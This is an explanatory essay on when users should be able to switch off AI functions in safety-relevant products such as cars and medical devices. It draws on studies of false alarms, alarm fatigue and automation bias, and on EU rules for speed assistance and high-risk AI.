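# When users should be able to switch off AI functions in safety-relevant software

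## What it means to switch off an AI function

Many cars, aircraft, hospital devices and industrial plants contain AI functions, meaning parts of a product or program whose output comes from a trained model. These functions make mistakes, and a wrong warning or action can put people at risk. One remedy is a switch that lets someone turn the function off. Turning it off also removes any protection the function gives when it is right, so it matters who may use the switch and when.

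One example is intelligent speed assistance, a car function that reads the speed limit from road signs with a camera, or looks it up on a digital map, and tells the driver when the car exceeds it. The European Union has required it in all new cars since July 2024. Suppose a driver is doing 80 km/h where the limit is 80. The truck ahead has a round "60" on its tarpaulin, the system misreads it as a road sign, and the car starts to beep.

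Heise's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* describes a car that mistook a symbol on a trailer's tarpaulin for a speed limit. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, part of an owner's manual, lists signs on other vehicles and on nearby roads among the known causes of error. Maps can also be wrong. A former owner of a Kia Soul EV complained in Which?'s *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’* that the car's loud alert was especially irritating when its navigation system had an outdated limit.

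Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for a little over 4,500 miles and checked whether the car showed the new speed limit each time it changed. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, the MG was wrong at about one change in four and the BMW, the best of the three, at about one in ten. All three cars still passed the EU's 90% threshold for approval, because the EU measures the share of distance driven with the correct limit on display, which was 91.3% for the MG. A car can show the correct limit along a long stretch of motorway and still miss the change at the exit, where the driver needs it.

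Three cars is a small sample, and a wrong display does not always produce a false alarm (a warning without a hazard). If the car reads a limit that is too high, it produces a miss, in which the driver speeds and gets no warning.

### Five responses to a wrong output

People use "turn it off" to mean several different things. Depending on the car, the driver behind the truck has up to five possible responses, and they differ in which functions stay on.

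| Response | What the driver does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Drives on at 80 and lets the beep end | Everything |
| Mute | Silences the sound | Sign reading, limit display, visual warning |
| Override | Pushes the accelerator against a car that is holding the speed down to 60 | Everything; the speed control pauses, then returns |
| Switch off | Turns off the warning, or the whole function | At most the limit display, until someone or something turns the rest back on |
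| Stop | Has no use for it against a beep; in a car that drives itself, brings it to a halt out of traffic | Only what keeps the car safe at rest |

Ignoring a speed warning takes little effort, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the sound to end after five seconds at most. But a driver can only ignore a function that leaves the controls alone. Some cars pass the detected speed limit to the adaptive cruise control, and Auto Express reported from the Thatcham tests that an implausible reading can then cause harsh braking or acceleration. If the driver ignores the braking, the car slows down in front of any traffic behind it.

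Muting an alert stops the signal without switching off the detection behind it. Patient monitors, the bedside devices that track vital signs such as heart rate, are a good example, although many of their alarms use simple thresholds rather than AI. On the device in ManualsLib's *Patient Monitor User Manual*, one key pauses the alarm sound for 120 seconds by default. The visual alarm stays on the screen next to a countdown, and the sound then resumes automatically.

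The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, names four such states: audio paused, audio off, alarm paused and alarm off. "Audio" covers only the sound, while "alarm" also covers the visual signals. Only the paused states have a time limit. Har-El's *Subclause 6.8*, a commentary on the standard, says that early drafts had many more states, with large tables to explain them. It says the committee could not agree on what belonged in the tables, and operators would never have remembered the distinctions. Har-El's *Subclause 6.8.1* warns designers that users may still shut an alarm off for a long time when they needed a short pause, or turn off the visual signals when they only wanted to silence the sound. Similarly, a driver who only wants to stop a beep may turn off the whole function because that is the button they found.

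A user can only override a function that restricts what they do. The Car Expert points out that speed assistance in most cars only warns, so a driver who keeps driving at 80 after the beep isn't overriding anything. Other cars cut engine power at the detected limit. The driver can override this by pressing the pedal further, but the control returns when the detected limit next drops.

Switching off an AI function prevents outputs it has not produced yet, including correct ones. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign body, says that systems which cut engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%. ETSC expected systems that only beep to be much less effective and knew of no research on them. A driver who switches off a beeping system therefore probably loses less protection, though nobody had measured how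 much that system provides when the rules came out.

Stopping applies to systems that are already acting. *Article 14*, the human-oversight rule of the EU's 2024 AI Act, describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". A safe state is one that poses no unacceptable risk even with the function inactive. A robot arm is usually safe when it stands still, but a car stopped in the fast lane is not. Switching off the function that is steering the car is even more dangerous, because the car keeps moving with nobody in control. The article also lists other options, such as disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, or deciding not to use the system at all.

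### Which functions are safety-relevant

Deciding whether users should be able to switch off an AI function becomes difficult when the function affects safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, provide a usable way to identify such functions. The Commission calls them "safety components", a status that helps determine whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk. An AI system can qualify as a safety component in two ways.

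An AI function can be safety-relevant because its provider (the organisation that supplies the system) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Clear examples are a camera system that detects a person inside a robot's work cell and triggers a safe stop, and a system that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. Evidence of this purpose can be found in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material.

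A system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if the appliance's design means that an AI malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A system that only plans heating times around the household's habits does not count, because its failure could at worst leave a room cold or raise the bill. Classification under this test depends on the system's architecture and the ways it can fail, so a provider cannot avoid the label by describing the product as a convenience. The draft also cites lane assistance, which can steer a car into a collision even if the manufacturer sells it as a better driving experience.

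In July, after the draft came out, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which sets out the purpose route and excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or optimisation. Under a separate paragraph, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the gas appliance remains covered. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

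The two routes can have opposite implications for the design of a switch. Turning off a function that exists to prevent harm removes protection, while turning off one that is dangerous only when it fails may remove a danger, provided the rest of the product can run safely without it. The gas burner, for instance, would need a fixed setting to fall back on. Speed assistance qualifies by both routes, at least in cars where it can influence the brakes.

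In the draft, the European Commission counts loss of function as a form of failure, alongside false positives and false negatives. The passage is about malfunctions, not a user's choice, but the people in the car are equally unprotected either way. A designer can therefore ask what happens to people without the function, whether it has broken down or been switched off.

### What the switch does to different kinds of function

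Speed assistance consists of several functions. The European Commission separates an information function that displays the limit, a warning function, and a control function that holds the speed down, and it lets the driver turn off either the whole set or only the warning or control. For example, Which? advises drivers who know a road where their car gets the limit wrong to turn off, on that road, the function that matches the car's speed to the detected limit.

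A warning function is silent when it is switched off, but also when it is working and the road is safe. A driver who has forgotten switching it off, or who has borrowed the car from someone who did, may take the silence to mean there is no danger. A dashboard light helps, which is why EU rules require one when speed assistance is fully off.

Software that recommends, for example by suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor, changes nothing until a person acts on it. The doctor can disregard a bad suggestion, but people tend to rely too much on automated outputs, which is known as automation bias. In the European Commission text of the oversight rule, this is a particular concern for systems that give information or recommendations. Users cannot unread a suggestion, so if the aim is an independent judgement, the recommendation has to be off before it appears, and the user must still be able to make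 the decision without it.

Other functions act, such as emergency lane keeping and automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation* lists both among the equipment for new EU cars. Emergency braking rarely activates, so a driver who turns it off will notice no difference until it would have braked, and by then there is no time to turn it back on. When a function that acts continuously, such as one that steers, is switched off, somebody has to take over the task immediately and know that they are doing so.

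The same list includes drowsiness and attention warning, which monitors the driver instead of the road, so the person being monitored may also control the switch. A half-asleep driver is in a poor position to judge that the drowsiness warning is wrong. But some drivers may object to having a camera pointed at their face, however accurate it is, and that is a reason for a switch even if the system makes no errors.

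### Who holds the switch

A private driver is an end user, with no training in the function, no colleague to check with and no organisation's rules to follow. Pilots, clinicians and plant controllers are operators, who have trained on the system and work under an organisation's rules. (The AI Act uses "operator" differently, as a collective word for companies such as providers, importers and distributors.) The deployer, such as a hospital, is a level above the operator. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer under the Act as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a driver on a private trip is not a deployer.

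Control can be split between these parties. On the patient monitor described above, any nurse can press the key that pauses the sound, but the length of the pause, 60, 120 or 180 seconds, sits in a maintenance menu behind a password. The hospital can thus decide how long a silence may last while the nurse decides when to have one. (The manual prints the password, so the barrier is not a high one.)

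The provider decides whether the product has a switch, and may also keep one for itself. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use of an AI system" that deployers already have. A provider could disable every unit of a connected product at once with a software update.

The driver can see that the "60" belongs to a truck but doesn't know how the function performs across a million trips, while the provider may have that data but can't see the truck. A mistake by the provider also has wider effects, because the provider's switch affects every car and the driver's affects only one.

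### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever controls the switch can err by leaving on a function that is doing harm or by turning off one that would have prevented it. If the driver behind the truck leaves speed assistance on, they may get more false beeps and, if the cruise control follows the detected limit, some unwanted braking. If they turn it off, they may enter a village at 80 without a warning twenty minutes later.

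Drivers notice false warnings more easily than missing ones, because a false warning annoys them immediately while a missing one makes no difference on most trips. When it does matter, the person hurt may be a pedestrian who had no say in the decision to switch the function off. Users who rely only on their own experience will therefore gather much more evidence for switching it off than against it.

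Whoever controls the switch cannot permanently sort functions into harmful and protective, because the same function can misread one speed-limit sign and read the next correctly. The BMW in the Thatcham tests showed the correct limit at about nine changes in ten. A driver who turned the function off after a single misreading would lose a correct display at most of the changes that followed. The case for switching off is stronger with the MG, but even its function was right about three times in four. These rates alone do not settle whether to switch off, because they do not measure the harm from a false beep or a missing one. Muting and overriding, if the product offers them, avoid part of the problem because they affect one output at a time.

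## How false alarms distract users and weaken their response

When the car behind the truck beeps, the driver glances at the dashboard and then looks along the road for a sign that isn't there, which distracts them from driving. After several false alarms, the driver expects the next beep to be false too and reacts late or not at all. Eventually they may mute the sound or switch the function off, and then the warning can't help them when they really are speeding.

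### Why rare hazards produce mostly false alarms

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that point to a real hazard. It depends on how often the hazard occurs (p), the share of hazards the function detects (d), and the share of harmless scenes it flags (f).

Positive predictive value = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of 1,000 scenes, and an AI function detects 95% of hazards and flags 1% of harmless scenes. In 100,000 scenes, the function detects 95 of the 100 hazards and raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 harmless scenes. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms the user hears, about 8.7%, are real.

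This function classifies about 99% of scenes correctly, but roughly ten of every eleven alarms are false. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) describes the same "accuracy paradox" in medical AI, where doctors can perceive an accurate system as inaccurate when few patients have the condition.

Fewer false alarms help, though less than one might hope. The table shows the result for 100,000 scenes if detection stays at 95%.

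| Harmless scenes flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 95 | about 500 | 16.0% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |

Halving the false-alarm rate nearly doubles the positive predictive value, but the user still gets roughly five false alarms for each real one. At the original false-alarm rate, catching all 100 hazards would raise the positive predictive value only from 8.7% to 9.1%. The frequency of the hazard matters far more. Where it occurs in 1 of 100 scenes, 49% of the original function's alarms would be real, so a product that is useful there can be a nuisance where the hazard is rarer.

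The table also shows an optimistic case. A designer can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence to trigger an alert, but the function then misses more hazards.

Researchers use "false-alarm rate" to mean either the share of harmless scenes that set off an alarm or the share of alarms that are false. The function in the example has a rate of 1% by the first definition and 91% by the second, so a vendor could accurately advertise a low rate while users accurately complain that most alarms are false.

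### Attention and time

Hospitals have measured the burden of alarms for longer than carmakers have, often on devices without AI. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites a study of intensive care in which staff faced an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. About 36% were real, so about 29 per patient per hour were false. For infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, 7.6% of alarms were real, a slightly lower share than in the worked example. In separate pump data that included both real and false alarms, staff cleared most alarms within a minute, but 8% took more than four minutes.

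Staff often can't save this time by ignoring an alarm, because they have to check it to find out whether it is false. A clinician interviewed for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and lung intensive care unit, estimated that 85% of alarms were false and said: "You are obligated by ethics to check every one of them." When asked about adding AI to the unit, all 14 participants brought up alarm fatigue, the dulled response that comes from too many alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms. The burden on staff is serious, but none of these figures measures harm to patients.

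Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool that flags suspected bleeding in brain scans. Only 18.5% agreed that false positives were rare enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% agreed that the extra time spent on them outweighed the benefits. About three in ten said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. Only 3% said they trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression, which suggests it rarely changed their minds. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure reading times or missed bleeds.

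### Slower reactions to real alarms

When false alarms weaken users' response to later alarms, researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report behind a 2007 journal paper, compared the damage from false alarms with the damage from misses. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

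The gauge left its range in 40 of 80 trials. A quarter of the students worked without help, and the rest had a voice alert. The alert was perfect for one group. For a second group, it caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. For the third, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The table's detection score (d′) measures how well students told failures from harmless trials, and higher is better.

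| Alert | Seconds to respond when a real alarm sounded | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (in comparable trials) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |

False alarms made students take about four times as long to respond to a real alarm. The students still confirmed 93% of real alarms, but they seem to have checked the gauge first. They were also slower and less accurate than students who had no alert, so they would have done better with the alert switched off. When an alert with many misses did sound, students responded significantly faster than those without an alert, but over all trials neither their speed nor their detection score differed significantly from the unaided group's.

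Each group had only eight students, the researchers dropped one outlier, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect. But the false-alarm group's response suffered even though 56% of its alarms were real, far more than the 8.7% in the worked example.

A single false alarm can slow drivers' response to a later real one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 people in a driving simulator that warned them when an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. Each driver got three warnings, one of them false. When an emergency vehicle did come, drivers whose first warning had been false delayed it by 8.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first warning was real.

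The damage was partly reversible. By the third warning, when everyone had seen one real and one false, the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, and the order of the first two warnings no longer mattered. So whether the first warning is correct may matter a good deal to a driver in a new car. Weibull and colleagues measured a delay that would matter to a patient waiting for an ambulance, but they measured it in a simulator.

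Other driving experiments have produced conflicting results on how closely drivers' responses follow the function's reliability. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warnings once some were false alarms, whether or not the system was otherwise fairly reliable. The article also lists earlier simulator studies in which drivers' responses tracked reliability, and others in which drivers responded about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

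### Losing trust in silence

Users judge separately whether to act when a warning sounds, which researchers call compliance, and whether to relax when there is no warning, which they call reliance. In theory, false alarms should affect only compliance, and misses should affect only reliance.

When the function in the worked example is silent, it is almost always right, because only 5 of 98,906 silent scenes (about 1 in 20,000) contain a hazard. A perfectly rational user would therefore relax between alarms, while still being sceptical of each one. If a function missed many hazards but never gave a false alarm, the same user would instead react at once to every alarm and keep watching for hazards it didn't report.

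Dixon and colleagues found that misses affected users roughly as the theory predicts. Students whose alert missed failures reacted to its alarms as fast as those with a perfect alert. They also watched the gauge closely enough to catch nearly all the failures the alert missed, but this made their joystick work worse.

False alarms also worsened performance while the alert was silent, which the theory did not predict. The alert never missed a failure for students in the false-alarm group, so they did not need to check the gauge until the voice sounded. They apparently kept checking it anyway, because their tracking error during the quiet periods averaged 243, compared with 131 or less in the groups with a perfect alert or none. The group with many misses averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243.

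Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may make users distrust the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. The extra interruptions could also have broken the students' concentration, and the experiment could not separate these explanations. Under either one, the driver with the beeping car would take the beeps less seriously and also keep glancing at the speed display when the car is quiet. Some distrust of silence is useful, though, since it protects against automation bias.

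### When experts keep responding

If the laboratory results carried over directly to air traffic control, unnecessary alerts should distract controllers and weaken their response. Controllers' software warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these conflict alerts in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts. For warnings about aircraft flying too low, the figure was 91%.

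*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar recordings to check whether controllers had stopped responding to alerts. The researchers examined 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and classed 47% as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore real ones more often or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not lose the required separation more often. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". In many cases, controllers had acted before the alert came.

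That last detail probably explains much of the result. A controller watches the traffic all the time and can judge a conflict without the alert, whereas Dixon's students had a gauge that was hard to read. Training may help too. The study measured a safety outcome in real operations, which the laboratory work could not do. But it compared only five facilities, and about half of their alerts were real. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period in a West African system and judged 313 to be false. The American result is weak evidence about how people behave when nearly all alerts are false.

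### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors also face many alerts when they prescribe. Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's other medicines, typically using a database of rules rather than a trained model, and warns of possible interactions. The doctor can override the alert and keep the order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published rates and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

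A doctor who overrides a useless alert has done the right thing, so even an override rate of 80% may not be a problem. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software ranked as very severe. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood-thinning treatments caused almost half of all the alerts.

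Other hospitals look much worse. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, also found large differences between types of alert. Reviewers judged 63% to 100% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but only 14% to 57% for alerts about prescribing for older patients.

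High override rates also don't prove that doctors are tired of alerts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. The paper proposes looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A doctor who overrode 80% of alerts on the first day and still overrides 80% a year later may never have found them useful. A doctor who used to act on the important alerts but no longer does has alert fatigue. These cases need different remedies, and a single override rate can't show which one is present.

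### Harm to patients

Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies, covering 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without the alerts. The alerts changed prescribing somewhat but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of these interactions to a 34% rise. If an alert prevents little harm, ignoring it or turning it off does little harm either, so a hospital needs to know what its alerts achieve before it treats a high override rate as a danger.

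Colonoscopy research measures AI false alarms more directly. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software draws a green box around suspected ones on the live video. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared two such systems in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*. Both found every polyp in a set of test videos, but system A drew 3.28 false boxes a minute and system B drew 1.24. Many of A's false boxes stayed on the screen for between a tenth of a second and a second, which the researchers argue is long enough for the doctor to start judging them.

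Eight doctors in Seoul then examined 3,047 patients, about half of them without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 44.3% of patients without AI, 43.4% with system A and 50.4% with system B. Among patients who had tissue removed, some of it proved clinically insignificant in 23.8% of those examined without AI, 29.2% with system A and 21.3% with system B. Patients examined with system A therefore had more needless removals than those examined without AI, and no better detection. Turning off system A would not have worsened any outcome that Chung and colleagues measured, whereas turning off system B would have meant finding fewer adenomas.

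The false alarms may not explain the whole difference, because the systems also had different training data and patients got AI according to their examination room rather than at random. Unlike surveys of annoyance, however, the study measured a harm to patients, the needless removal of tissue. Adenoma detection is a less direct measure of patient outcomes, since the study did not follow patients to see who developed cancer.

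The effect may also build up during a working day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. In a doctor's first three procedures of the day, the detection rate was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without. In later procedures it was 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without, so the advantage disappeared. Ordinary tiredness is a less likely explanation, because unassisted detection held steady. The researchers suspect alert fatigue, but they did not measure how doctors responded to individual alerts.

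These results are not a case against AI in colonoscopy. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20%, but doctors also removed 39% more of a usually harmless kind of polyp. The number of false positives depends on the product and its version. *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer system with experienced doctors on still images and found that the system produced no more false positives than they did.

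Deaths are the hardest outcome to interpret. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related injuries to patients between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. The real figures may be up to ten times higher. These counts show that failures involving alarms can kill, but an injury can be alarm-related even if earlier false alarms hadn't weakened the staff's response.

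### Why people turn alarms off

The American psychologist Robert Sorkin addressed the last step of the chain, users switching alarms off, in a 1988 paper titled *Why are people turning off our alarms?* According to his obituary in Acoustics Today, *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019), his answer was that designers set the alarm's threshold so that it produced many false alarms. On this view, users who switch off an alarm are reacting to the designer's earlier decision. The designer has a reason to prefer a low threshold, since a miss can end in an accident that is blamed on the product, while the user has to put up with the false alarms.

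Sorkin's remedy was a "likelihood alarm", whose threshold takes the situation into account. The formula for positive predictive value supports this idea, because a threshold that produces mostly real alarms where hazards are common will produce mostly false ones where they are rare. No fixed threshold therefore suits every situation. Hospitals can also remove individual alerts. If the alert for that one pair of blood thinners proved unnecessary, removing it would eliminate nearly half of the very severe alerts and leave the others running.

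Users who can't change the threshold may resort to less precise measures. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a paper on a questionnaire about alarm fatigue, lists turning down the volume, turning alarms off and responding slowly among its typical signs. Muting a warning can slow responses even when the warning stays visible. In Weibull and colleagues' simulator study, drivers who only saw the warning held up the emergency vehicle for 5.41 seconds on average, compared with 3.37 seconds for those who heard it.

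## Why users follow wrong outputs, and what a switch can do about it

A driver who turns off a beeping speed warning has noticed that something is wrong, but many wrong outputs attract no attention. If the car fails to read the sign at the entrance to a village and goes on showing 80 where the limit is 50, no beep sounds. A driver who relies on the display will carry on at 80 without thinking about the switch.

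Automation bias therefore makes a switch less effective as protection against AI errors. Users have to notice a fault before they can respond by switching the function off, and people who rely too much on a function are less likely to look for faults.

### Acting on a wrong output and missing an unreported hazard

Users make an error of commission when they act on a wrong output although other available information contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who doesn't correct a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan. The driver in the village makes both errors: they believe the displayed 80, and they take the silence to mean that their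 speed is legal.

In both cases the contradicting information has to be available to the user. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction with nothing to check it against is badly informed rather than biased, and would have no reason to use a switch.

The best-known demonstration is a flight-simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. During a simulated engine fire, an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots shut it down despite contrary instrument readings, compared with only 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

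Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants who had it missed events that it failed to report, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted fully reliable instruments. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

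### Why people check less

Checking takes effort, and people tend to save effort when they can. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that users treat automated output as a shortcut that replaces their own search for information. Other researchers put more weight on trust, meaning that users believe the system is more capable than it is. The two explanations are compatible. In the Skitka group's earlier work, believing that the computer had better judgement strongly predicted who would follow its wrong recommendations, but the correct information was easy to find in that work. The group argued that effort and attention matter more when the correct information is hard to find.

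Users quickly come to trust a system that has worked well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email by Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had tested the company's Autopilot driver assistance in 2016. He wrote that he "got so comfortable under Autopilot" that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. The paper also cites a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones.

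Better performance can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch. If a function is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a user who checks every one will find nothing wrong 999 times, and most people would stop checking long before the error came. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) conclude in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, from decades of automation research, that human oversight is fragile when it depends on somebody spotting errors, because people monitor a system less as it becomes more reliable. False alarms have roughly the opposite effect, so a provider that removes them may turn its users' distrust into too much trust.

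The form of the output matters too. Users are more prone to the bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps them analyse a situation. They are also more prone to it when the system does not show a confidence level for each case. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer more when an output is hard to verify.

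Time pressure and heavy workloads leave users less attention for checking outputs. A user who has no time to verify an output also has no time to decide whether to switch the function off. But a lighter workload doesn't eliminate automation bias, which researchers have also found in people with a single task, such as reading scans or heart traces.

Experience is an unreliable protection. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

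### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an influential 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

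Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped here but was far from enough.

The effect may be a different size in real clinics, because no patient depended on the ratings and the fake product made far more mistakes than a real one would. The figures also compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done with the AI off.

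Training in the weaknesses of AI did not stop doctors from following wrong outputs in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged, while for the other half the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six.

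Doctors with the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Because the researchers planted the errors, a newer model would not necessarily have helped. It would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might follow those just as readily.

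The doctors in this trial had something close to a switch, since they could choose not to read the recommendation for any case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted the model. Being able to ignore it did not protect the group that received the errors, presumably because they didn't know which three cases to handle without it. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the course may still have reduced the damage.

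Judging an off switch requires knowing how well users perform without the function. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers would have found many more of these cancers with the AI off, although the study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy to below the level without AI.

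But nobody can tell in advance which mammograms show a cancer that the AI will miss. A Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. A clinic that turned the AI off altogether would find some of the cancers its readers now overlook but miss a larger number that the AI helps them find.

People also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a human. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. Doctors who are unsure seem to rely on whatever advice they get.

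### Does the user notice in time?

The argument against relying on a switch is that it protects users from a wrong output only if they notice the error. Automation bias is a failure to notice such errors, so the users who most need the switch are the least likely to use it.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* supports this. The 185 medical students in the study became more accurate on average after using AI, but 65 of them improved and 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could tell that the AI had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them. Students who can't tell the difference have no basis for deciding when to turn the AI off.

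Some users do notice, so the argument is too simple in that respect. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which users don't consult the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the system anyway. Their example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three crew members. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the targets even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

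Strong automation bias further weakens the case for a switch. An operator who sees the conflict and decides that the system must be right won't turn it off, however well the switch is designed. Something similar may have happened in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where doctors answered first and then saw a model's output. They tended to give biased outputs neutral or poor ratings, yet after seeing one they often kept their answer or changed it for the worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, and keeping a correct answer was not a mistake.

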